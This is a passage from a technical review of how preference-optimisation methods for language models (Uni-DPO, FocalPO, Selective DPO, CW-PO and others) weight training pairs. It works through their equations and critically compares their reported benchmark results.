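Here $\bar m$ is the implicit margin with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length. The quality weight depends on the score gap between the answers, with scores $S_w$ and $S_l$:

$$w_{\mathrm{qual}}=\sigma\big(\eta\,(S_w-S_l)\big),\qquad \eta=0.7.$$

A pair scored 5 against 1 gets a quality weight of 0.94, and one scored 4 against 3.75 gets 0.54. The weight cannot go below 0.5 when the chosen answer has the higher score, so the clearest pair gets less than twice the weight of a tie, although Peng and colleagues describe the weight as filtering out uncertain pairs. On the maths data, where score gaps are larger, the weight also levels off. The equation pair, with two correct answers and a gap of 2.66, gets 0.87, and the intercept pair, with one wrong answer and a gap of 9.90, gets 1.00.

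The performance weight is a modified focal factor:

$$w_{\mathrm{perf}}=\big[1-\sigma(s-\tau_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]^{\gamma},\qquad s=\beta\,\big(A(y_w)-A(y_l)\big).$$

As in SimPO, $A(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy. The threshold $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for every pair, whereas the original focal factor uses the reference model's own preference, which varies from pair to pair.

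When the reference model already strongly favours the chosen answer, the original factor stays high until the policy favours it more strongly still, even though the policy may not need to learn anything from the pair. Peng and colleagues blame this for the instability they saw when training Llama 3 8B Base on UltraFeedback. The size of the gradient spiked repeatedly with the original factor and stayed much smoother with the modified one. However, they introduced length normalisation and the fixed threshold together, so the comparison doesn't show which change stabilised training.

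The fixed threshold also gives pairs different weights from the first training step. Take the two answers from the SimPO example, with average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2, and let $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=3$. With the original focal factor, the pair starts at a gradient weight of 0.19 whichever answer is the chosen one. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, and before the quality weight is applied, it starts at 0.19 if the chosen answer is the more probable one and at 0.49 if it is the less probable one. Uni-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the initial model ranks wrongly, which are the pairs on which DPO's weight tends to fade too early. Its loss still contains DPO's margin against the reference model, so some of that fading remains.

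The likelihood term raises the chosen answer's average log-probability only when the answer is less probable than under the reference model, as in DPO-Positive, and its score reaches a set level. For UltraFeedback, this level was 3.2, the median score of the chosen answers. Peng and colleagues' pseudocode replaces the first condition with the sign of the difference in log-probability, so the term would make a good answer less probable once it became more probable than under the reference model. This discrepancy hardly matters in the text experiments, where $\lambda$ is only 0.001. For the pair that starts at 0.19, the preference part of the loss pushes on the chosen answer hundreds of times as hard as the likelihood term does. In the maths experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the likelihood term has a real influence.

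### Results against DPO and SimPO

Peng and colleagues followed SimPO's training set-up. They trained Llama 3 8B Base and Qwen2.5 7B on the answers in UltraFeedback, and the instruction-tuned Llama model on pairs of its own answers. GPT-4o judged the answers for every win rate.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | DPO | 15.5 | 15.9 |
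| | SimPO | 19.4 | 23.4 |
| | Uni-DPO | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 43.7 | 32.6 |
| | SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| | Uni-DPO | 47.2 | 37.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | SimPO | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| | Uni-DPO | 54.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SimPO | 20.9 | 39.5 |
| | Uni-DPO | 25.8 | 43.5 |

Uni-DPO has the highest score in every comparison. On Arena-Hard, it leads SimPO by 8 points with Gemma but by only half a point with Llama 3 8B Base, where the 95% confidence interval extends almost 2 points either way. Each result comes from a single training seed.

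Uni-DPO also scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, but some of the small SimPO models were weak baselines. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO wrote AlpacaEval answers averaging 6,626 tokens and won less than 1% of comparisons after length correction. With Uni-DPO, its answers averaged 3,591 tokens and its win rate was 6.5%.

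Other tests of the Llama Base model gave mixed results. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score rose from 46.7 before preference training to 63.5 with SimPO and 67.0 with Uni-DPO. But on CommonsenseQA, SimPO raised the score from 66.8 to 70.4, while Uni-DPO lowered it to 57.7. Under IFEval's strict scoring, the model trained with Uni-DPO followed 38.1% of checkable instructions, compared with 40.5% for both DPO and SimPO.

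For mathematics, Peng and colleagues had the model write eight solutions to each problem. A rule checked the final answers, and a separate reward model scored the steps. The chosen solution had to be correct and to score higher than the rejected one. This produced 20,000 pairs, which all three methods used. Averaged over eight maths tests, the results were:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
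|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.2 | 42.1 | 45.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 39.1 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 56.8 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO also averaged 56.8. About 1.3 points of Uni-DPO's 3.1-point lead over SimPO at that size come from solving four more of the 40 problems in the AMC 2023 competition.

### Which part of Uni-DPO produces the gain

Uni-DPO changes several things at once, so its lead over DPO does not measure the effect of weighting alone. Peng and colleagues removed one component of Uni-DPO at a time and tested the result on both Llama models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by Arena-Hard scores.

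| Version | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full Uni-DPO | 23.8 / 23.9 | 47.2 / 37.3 |
| Without the performance weight | 22.1 / 21.4 | 44.2 / 37.0 |
| Without the quality weight | 19.7 / 22.8 | 44.7 / 36.1 |
| Without length normalisation | 5.2 / 2.7 | 47.0 / 38.4 |
| Without the likelihood term | 22.4 / 23.3 | 46.2 / 37.6 |

Removing length normalisation eliminated the benefit of training for the Base model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 5.7% before training. It made almost no difference to the Instruct model. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Base model initially reflects human preferences less well and is harder to train on other models' answers.

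The settings may also have been unsuitable without normalisation. If $\beta$ stayed at 2, the value for the full method, it would be 20 times the 0.1 common in ordinary DPO. The performance weight would depend mostly on length. With an average log-probability of −1 per token, a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would give $s=-200$ and a weight of 1. Swapping the lengths would give $s=200$ and a weight of almost 0. Training would then ignore most pairs whose chosen answer was much shorter than the rejected one. The collapse shows that this version of the method needs normalisation on the Base model, but it doesn't explain the lead over SimPO, which also normalises for length.

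Without the quality weight, the Base model's length-controlled win rate was 19.7%, about the same as SimPO's 19.4%. The performance weight was still in place, so emphasising unlearned pairs was not enough on its own to beat SimPO on this measure. Removing the performance weight instead lowered the win rate by only 1.7 points, close to the standard error of about 1.4 points that Peng and colleagues give for the raw win rate. These results suggest that most of the gain depends on the judge's scores, which DPO and SimPO do not use.

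The other columns are less clear. The performance weight mattered more than the quality weight for the Base model on Arena-Hard and for the Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2. Peng and colleagues did not report results with both weights removed and everything else unchanged, which would have measured the weights' combined effect. A 4-point gain is also surprising for a quality weight with such a narrow range, and a few more seeds would show whether it is real.

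The gain also depends on the settings. With a threshold of 0.8, the Base model's Arena-Hard score was 21.4 at $\gamma=1$, the same as without the performance weight. It peaked at 23.9 at $\gamma=3$ and fell to 17.1 at $\gamma=10$. With $\gamma=3$ and a threshold of 0.05, it was 14.9, so a badly set weight can be much worse than none. Peng and colleagues chose their settings using these Arena-Hard scores, which may inflate their results on that benchmark.

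The judge does not have to be a very strong model. The Base model scored 24.2 on Arena-Hard when Qwen2.5 72B supplied the UltraFeedback scores, and 23.9 when GPT-4 supplied them. MADPO also adjusts pair weights with outside information, using the margins of a separately trained reward model.

### Weights from the pass rate in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so a low pass rate is better evidence of real difficulty than a negative margin on a pair with a doubtful label. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) use this in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*. They sample 16 solutions to each problem from the model before training and count the correct and incorrect ones, $P_c$ and $P_e$. If at least one solution is correct, the weight is essentially

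$$w=1+\frac{\alpha}{N}\cdot\frac{P_e}{P_c},$$

with $N=16$ and $\alpha=1$. If none is correct, it is $1+\alpha P_e/N$, which equals 2 when all 16 are wrong. A problem solved once gets 1.94, one solved four times gets 1.19, and one solved eight times gets 1.06. Only problems that the model almost never solves therefore get much extra weight. Problems that it always solves drop out, because they provide no rejected answer.

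Ma and colleagues put the weight $w$ inside the logistic function, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(wm)$ and the gradient weight is $w\,\sigma(-wm)$. With $w=2$, the pairs with margins of −3, 0 and +3 get gradient weights of 2.00, 1.00 and 0.005. A pair with $w=2$ counts for more than in DPO until its margin reaches about 0.9, and for less after that. Putting the weight there has the same effect as raising the temperature for that pair. DA-DPO also adjusts the temperature according to estimated difficulty.

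Ma and colleagues added the weights to DPO, DPO-Positive, SimPO and IPO. They trained two Qwen2 models and GLM4 9B on problems derived from the MATH dataset and tested them on the 500 problems in MATH500. The weights raised the score in 8 of 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in 2 and lowered it in 2. For DPO, the gains were 0.8 points with Qwen2 1.5B, 1.8 with Qwen2 7B and 1.0 with GLM4. The average gain over all 12 comparisons was about 0.6 points, or three problems. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, scores fell as often as they rose. These results are compatible with a small benefit but do not establish one.

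The source of the chosen answers may have limited the method. Ma and colleagues found that training worked better when the chosen solution was one of the model's own correct solutions instead of the dataset's solution, whose style the model might copy without learning the reasoning. But when all 16 attempts fail, only the dataset's solution is available, so the pairs with the highest weights have the less useful kind of chosen answer. The problem was worse for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which failed on many questions and wrote in a very different style from the dataset's solutions.

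Recent work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers also suggests that the hardest problems should not always get the most weight. In this setting the model learns only from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no correct attempt to reinforce. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes this shortage of correct attempts as the bottleneck on hard questions, and warns that equal weighting may waste computation on questions the model has already mastered.

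In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) measured which problems should get the most weight. If $p$ is the share of attempts that solve a problem, a standard method gives the problem an influence proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p=0.5$. Multiplying this by $1-p$ moves the peak to $p=1/3$. In experiments with models of 7 billion to 35 billion parameters, focusing on problems with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, a problem in that range gets a weight of at most 1.19.

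The best weighting may also change during training. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports that easier questions brought larger gains early in reinforcement learning and harder ones helped more after progress levelled off. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar order to preference pairs in *DynamicFocalPO*, which starts with correctly ranked pairs and gradually adds harder ones. Focal weighting in DPO has no such schedule, and any pair the model misranks early gains weight immediately.

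## Less weight on pairs the model gets wrong

Giving misranked pairs more weight makes sense only if they are worth learning. A negative implicit margin may instead mean that the label is wrong, or that the pair requires a skill the model lacks. Extra weight then reinforces the labelling error or encourages the model to memorise the label.

As a model improves, mislabelled pairs make up a growing share of the pairs with negative margins. They become the majority once the flip rate exceeds the share of pairs that the model ranks against the true preference. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference training data is noisy. "Noisy" may also cover pairs on which annotators disagree, so the true flip rate could be lower.

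FocalPO responds to this problem by slightly reducing the weight of misranked pairs. Selective DPO removes the hardest pairs before training.

### The FocalPO loss

Liu and colleagues derived FocalPO by reversing the focal factor $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p=\sigma(m)$. Changing the exponent to $-\gamma$ would favour pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but training with this factor often produced undefined gradients. They therefore used $p^\gamma$ instead:

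$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FocalPO}}=-p^{\gamma}\log p.$$

They call this an approximation, although the two factors behave differently. As $p$ approaches 1, $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$ grows without limit while $p^\gamma$ levels off at 1. For two pairs with opposite margins, however, the ratio of the weights is the same under both factors. With $\gamma=0.05$, both give 16% more weight to a pair with a margin of +3 than to one with a margin of −3.

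Since $dp/dm=p(1-p)$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-p^\gamma\log p\big]=-p^\gamma(1-p)-\gamma\,p^\gamma(1-p)\log p,$$

and the gradient weight is the negative of this:

$$p^{\gamma}\,(1-p)\,(1+\gamma\log p).$$

The middle factor is DPO's own weight. The other two are below 1 and shrink as $p$ falls, so FocalPO lowers every pair's weight, with the largest reductions for badly misranked pairs. The last factor comes from differentiating the pair weight, and it turns negative when $\log p$ is below $-1/\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the pair weight $\sigma(m)$, the earlier example of a weight that reverses the update, and the reversal begins at a margin of about −0.54. With the published $\gamma=0.05$, it begins at −20, which training is very unlikely to reach.

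| Implicit margin | DPO | FocalPO, $\gamma=0.05$ | FocalPO, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At $\gamma=0.05$, the weight in Liu and colleagues' formula peaks at a margin near −2.2, where it is 0.71, compared with 0.47 at zero. They describe the weight as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero, but moving the peak to zero would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.42. Training would then favour the rejected response in any pair with a margin below −2.3.

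FocalPO therefore still gives misranked pairs more weight than learned ones. The pair at −3 has about 15 times the weight of the pair at +3, compared with 20 times under DPO. Adding a target margin of only 0.35 to DPO would lower the ratio by about the same amount. For margins between −1 and +1, FocalPO multiplies DPO's weight by 0.87 to 0.97. With $\beta=0.01$, which Liu and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, a pair leaves that range only after the difference between its answers' log-probabilities shifts by more than 100.

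The stated reason for FocalPO is Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings. That finding concerns the policy's raw probabilities, whereas FocalPO's weight depends on the implicit margin. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 30 higher than the chosen one's, and training with $\beta=0.1$ has narrowed the difference to 20. The raw ranking is still wrong, but the margin is $0.1 \times (30 - 20) = +1$, so FocalPO treats the pair as correctly ranked and leaves its weight almost unchanged. Many of the pairs that DPO fails to correct have a wrong raw ranking but a positive margin.

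### FocalPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Base on UltraFeedback, and Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers that a reward model had labelled. They fixed $\gamma$ at 0.05 for both models.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| | SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
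| | FocalPO | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B Base | DPO | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| | SimPO | 21.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| | FocalPO | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 |

The length-controlled gain of 6.5 points for Llama is surprisingly large for such a small change to the pair weights. The raw win rate rose by only 2.3 points, which suggests that FocalPO's answers were shorter than DPO's. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 1.5 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. For Llama, Liu and colleagues tried four learning rates with each method and reported the best result. Neighbouring rates differed by at least 20%, while FocalPO changes the weight of any pair with a margin above −2 by less than that. Training each method with several seeds would show how much of the gain comes from the loss rather than from chance or tuning.

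The Llama model's results on other tests were mixed. Compared with DPO, FocalPO raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.3 to 59.7 but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 75.4 to 72.6.

Liu and colleagues also trained one model with the original focal factor, $(1-p)^\gamma$ with $\gamma=1$, to emphasise misranked pairs, and another with $p^\gamma$ and $\gamma=0.05$ to emphasise correctly ranked ones. The first model did worse than DPO and the second did better. They concluded that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

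The two exponents differ by a factor of 20, so the experiment varied the strength of the reweighting as well as its direction. DPO gives a pair at a margin of −3 about 20 times the weight of a pair at +3. The original factor raises that ratio to about 235, while FocalPO lowers it only to 15. If both had used an exponent of 0.05, the ratios would have been 22 and 15. If both had used 1, FocalPO would have pushed many misranked pairs away from their labels. The two models also shared a learning rate, although the original factor makes weights shrink much sooner as the margin grows. At a margin of +1 its weight is 0.13, half that of FocalPO, so it may have needed a higher rate. The experiment is evidence that strongly emphasising misranked pairs can do harm, but a mild emphasis might not.

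### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues made a much larger change with Selective DPO. It ranks every pair by its validation loss, keeps the easiest pairs (half of the dataset for UltraFeedback), and discards the rest. A fresh copy of the starting model then trains on the remaining pairs from easy to hard, using the ordinary DPO loss.

The best evidence for dropping hard pairs comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with three seeds each. They compared DPO on all the data in random order, on all the data from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. In the sorted runs, performance declined when training reached the hard pairs. They reported an average loss in win rate of 9.4% on UltraFeedback. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came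 from leaving out the hard pairs.

This comparison is fairly well controlled. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the standard run and reused it for the other two, which if anything favours standard DPO. However, a reward model scored the answers, and its scores may reflect the preferences of whichever judge labelled the training data.

They then evaluated the full method on the usual benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

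| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| | SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| | SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

These gains are less reliable than those in the controlled experiment. Most of the baseline scores come from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, while Gao and colleagues tuned Selective DPO's learning rate over five values. They also used results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts to choose the 50% cutoff. The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled win rate, and they acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

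*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a later replication of Selective DPO that did not find the length-controlled gain. It used the published validation losses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but a length-controlled rate of 8.9%, compared with 9.4%. On Mistral 7B, its length-controlled rate was 3.9%, compared with 5.1% for DPO. It did slightly better than DPO on Qwen2.5 7B. The replication isn't decisive either, because the paper proposes a competing method and its length-controlled rates for both DPO and Selective DPO are far below those that Gao and colleagues reported. But it suggests that longer answers account for much of the improvement on Llama.

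Dropping hard pairs can also weaken skills that chat benchmarks barely test. Mistral 7B scored 40.7 on GSM8K before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say this is because many of the hard pairs involve mathematics and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6. The Llama model also scored lower with Selective DPO (48.8) than with DPO (54.8), but Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected.

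### Attempts to make hard pairs useful

Wrong labels probably did not cause most of the harm, since correcting them helped much less than dropping the pairs. On UltraFeedback, the label reversals described earlier raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by less than 1 point, while Selective DPO's reported gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama.

Gao and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the model as if each label had only a 60% chance of being right. This changed the two win rates by +0.1 and −0.5 points. They also mixed random pairs into every batch of the sorted run to check whether the sudden change in the kind of data was to blame. This didn't help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate.

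These failures weaken the case for label noise but don't rule it out, because label smoothing, for example, treats good and bad labels alike. In one of the three hardest pairs in the small dataset, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. Both answers add the punctuation, but the chosen one also adds a long, unrequested description of the route. Gao and colleagues regard this label as wrong, and they describe the hardest pairs in general as likely to be mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex. The decline was also steeper on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the small dataset, which has cleaner labels. These findings suggest that label noise plays a larger role than Gao and colleagues imply in their main conclusion, that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity.

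Another option is to train on only the chosen answer in a hard pair. MixDPO, the method proposed in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, first applies DPO to pairs with large score gaps, then supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answers in pairs with gaps below 0.5. An ablation on Llama 3 8B kept the first stage the same and then compared DPO on the small-gap pairs, supervised fine-tuning on their chosen answers, and no further training. Fine-tuning gave the best length-controlled win rate.

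The chosen answer in a near tie may thus be worth imitating even when the contrast with the rejected answer is harmful. This would fit the gradient analysis above, where lowering the probability of a very similar rejected answer can also lower the chosen one's. MixDPO's full results are less consistent. On Llama it raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, but its Arena-Hard score was 16.6, below DPO's 20.4. Fine-tuning on all pairs with gaps below 1.5 cut the length-controlled rate to 3.8%. Selecting pairs by score gap also gives different pairs than selecting by validation loss, so MixDPO might not make the pairs that Selective DPO removes useful for training.

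### Model size and earlier training

To test whether hard pairs exceed a model's capacity, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the small dataset, with the pairs ordered from easy to hard. They ran each size ten times, fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to train on. The peak was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

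A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so label noise alone does not easily explain this trend. But each run makes a single pass through the sorted pairs, so a model that has seen more of the data has also had more updates. Larger models might peak later partly because they benefit from more updates. The experiment used one model family and about 7,000 pairs, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to other datasets.

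Capacity in this sense depends on more than the number of parameters. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* compares the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts (whose sampled answers have the lowest average reward) with random samples of the same size from the other prompts. Each model was trained with DPO on its own answers, ranked by a reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column averages three runs.

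| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The difference almost disappears for Llama 3.1 Instruct, although it is the same size as the Tülu model. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already the stronger model, so its earlier training may have given it skills that the hard prompts require.

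The hard prompts improved every model when used alone, but adding them to the easier prompts slightly lowered the win rates of Tülu and Mistral. For Tülu, improving the chosen answers with more samples or a model with 70 billion parameters didn't solve the problem. Moving from easy prompts to hard ones during training didn't help either, but training on only the easiest 30% did.

### Why opposite schemes both report gains

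Differences in model size or training data cannot fully explain the disagreement. Uni-DPO emphasises pairs the model has not learned and Selective DPO removes the hardest pairs, yet both report large gains over DPO for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback.

The two methods define difficulty differently. Uni-DPO measures how well the policy currently fits a pair, so the pair's weight changes as the policy learns. Selective DPO uses models that have never trained on the pair, so a high validation loss means that training on other pairs did not enable them to predict its label. Most pairs the policy has not yet learned early in training are not hard by Selective DPO's measure. A developer could therefore remove the pairs with the highest validation loss and still give more weight to the remaining pairs that the model has yet to learn.

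Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that the middle of the range is most useful. They estimated each pair's influence, which is how far a training step on that pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set, by taking the dot product of the pair's gradient and the average validation gradient. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately.

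When the model was trained on the third of pairs with the lowest influence, the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin became negative. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, where a few pairs gain very large margins while the margins of many others shrink. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. Influence also correlated with the implicit margin, with a coefficient of 0.67 for the Llama model, so pairs with very low margins tended to be in the harmful lowest third. But pairs with very high margins were not the most useful, which counts against simply favouring pairs the model already ranks correctly.

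Zhang and colleagues then built a filter that needs less computation and keeps pairs in the middle range of both the implicit margin and a second measure based on validation data. Training on the 64% of UltraFeedback it selected raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 87.1%, while a random 64% gave 75.9%. The filter selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families, so a pair that helps one model may be useless or harmful to another.

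Qi and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the others. They trained Tülu 3 8B on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. On three of four datasets, this matched or exceeded the length-controlled win rate from training on all the pairs. On UltraFeedback the two win rates were almost equal, at 18.41% and 18.44%. Much of this success was possible because the model needed little data. A random 10% of UltraFeedback gave 17.5%, and across the four datasets the low-margin pairs beat random ones by only 0.9 to 1.3 points.

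Qi and colleagues also report beating a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but the comparison is weak evidence about Selective DPO. They describe SDPO as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. Every method in the comparison also kept only 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues used 50% on UltraFeedback.

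Deng, Zhong and colleagues' experiment contradicts Qi and colleagues more directly. Training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative margins gave far worse results than training on random pairs. One possible reason is that the two groups calculated margins with different models. Deng, Zhong and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs, while Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had extensive preference training. The experiments also differed in the number of pairs selected and the models trained on them, so the cause remains unclear.

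The strength of the weighting matters as well as its direction. The ratio of the weight on the pair at −3 to the weight on the pair at +3 is similar for FocalPO and DPO, despite their opposite descriptions, but thousands of times larger for focal loss with $\gamma=3$. Selective DPO gives half the pairs no weight, whatever their margins during training, which none of these losses can do.

The methods still differ in whether they have any evidence that a hard pair's label is right. Liu and colleagues tested a strong emphasis on misranked pairs without such evidence, and it did worse than DPO. Uni-DPO combined an even larger focal exponent with a judge's scores, which seem to account for much of its gain. Ma and colleagues' pass rates in mathematics also guard against wrong labels, because a program checks the answers. Extra weight on hard pairs is therefore safest when something other than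 the model's own margin supports the label.

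## Weights from the confidence of a judge or of the model

Focal loss and FocalPO weight a pair by how well the policy ranks it. Other methods replace this ranking with a different signal. Confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO) uses the confidence of a small model that labels the pairs, MADPO and MixDPO use the score gap between the answers, and weighted preference optimisation (WPO) uses the probability that the policy would write the two answers. Score gaps barely correlate with implicit margins, so weighting by score gap can favour quite different pairs from weighting by margin.

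### A small model that labels the pairs

CW-PO is for developers who have many pairs of answers but human labels for only some of them. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, start with a small pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. They train this annotator on the human-labelled pairs, using the reward model's loss from RLHF. The annotator then scores both answers in every remaining pair, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. Finally, a larger model trains on the newly labelled pairs with DPO or another preference loss, multiplied by the pair weight

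$$C=2\sigma(d)-1,$$

where $d$ is the annotator's score gap. The weight is 0 for a tie, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(d)$ is the annotator's probability that its label is right. The weight is therefore the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. With a gap of 1, these chances are 73% and 27%. This holds only if the annotator's probabilities are accurate. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated, but they don't show how often the annotator is right at each level of confidence.

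Weighting by confidence can reduce the influence of pairs whose labels are arbitrary. In one pair from HH-RLHF, the dataset of human comparisons, the prompt is a question about why George Bush didn't go to war with Iraq, and both answers are "You're welcome." Any label on this pair is arbitrary, and the annotator's confidence in its own label is only 0.03.

In the experiments, OPT 125M and Qwen2.5 0.5B were the annotators, labelling data for larger models from the same two families. The annotator usually trained on 30% of the human labels, and the policy trained on the other 70% of the pairs, with the annotator's labels in place of the human ones. The main measure was how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above that of a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The table compares CW-PO, applied to DPO, with plain DPO on the full set of human labels. TL;DR is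 a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Dataset | OPT 1.3B, DPO with all labels | OPT 1.3B, CW-PO with 30% | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO with all labels | Qwen2.5 7B, CW-PO with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-PO won seven of the eight comparisons. Afzali and colleagues emphasise that it scored 70.3% with 20% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, against 69.7% for plain DPO with all of them. However, that lead of 0.6 points comes from a single run, and the table also gives higher scores of 71.9% and 72.7% for plain DPO with all the HH-RLHF labels.

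The scores of CW-PO and plain DPO may also not be comparable, because their baselines may differ. Each policy started from supervised fine-tuning on the answers labelled as chosen, and those labels came from the annotator for CW-PO and from people for plain DPO. If each policy was scored against its own starting model, a weaker start would make a high score easier to get. A direct comparison avoids this problem, and for Qwen2.5 7B the reward model preferred CW-PO's answer to plain DPO's on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets.

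Afzali and colleagues also compare CW-PO with an earlier method that trains on a weak model's labels without weighting them, and report an average lead of 5.2 points. That lead reflects a difference in labels as well as the weighting. The earlier method gets its labels from a weak model's implicit rewards, and these matched the human labels only 55% of the time, compared with 65% for CW-PO's annotators. A better test of the weighting keeps the annotator the same. On HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.2% with all the annotator's labels at equal weight, 71.3% with only the most confident 30%, and 75.2% with CW-PO. The figures for OPT 1.3B were 65.9%, 67.7% and 69.9%. Single runs vary a good deal, though. Plain DPO on human labels scored 61.8% for the Qwen model in this experiment and 71.1% in another comparison on the same dataset.

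The shape of the weight seems to matter too. Replacing $C$ with $\sigma(d)$, which never falls below 0.5 (like Uni-DPO's quality weight), lowered the Qwen model's average over the three HH-RLHF tests from 72.7% to 69.4%. $C$ may have done better because it gives ties no weight, although a third option, the gap itself capped at 1, also gives them none and did worst, at 68.4%.

Surprisingly, labels that match human ones only 65% of the time can train a better model than the human labels. One likely reason is that a model with 125 million parameters can learn only fairly simple patterns, which a larger model can easily learn from its labels, whereas human labels also contain slips and disagreements that no pattern predicts. If so, CW-PO resembles Selective DPO, which drops pairs whose labels a model cannot predict after training on other pairs, except that CW-PO trains on the reversed label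 when the annotator confidently contradicts a human one. The result may also be an artefact of the evaluation, because the reward model used as judge may favour the same simple patterns.

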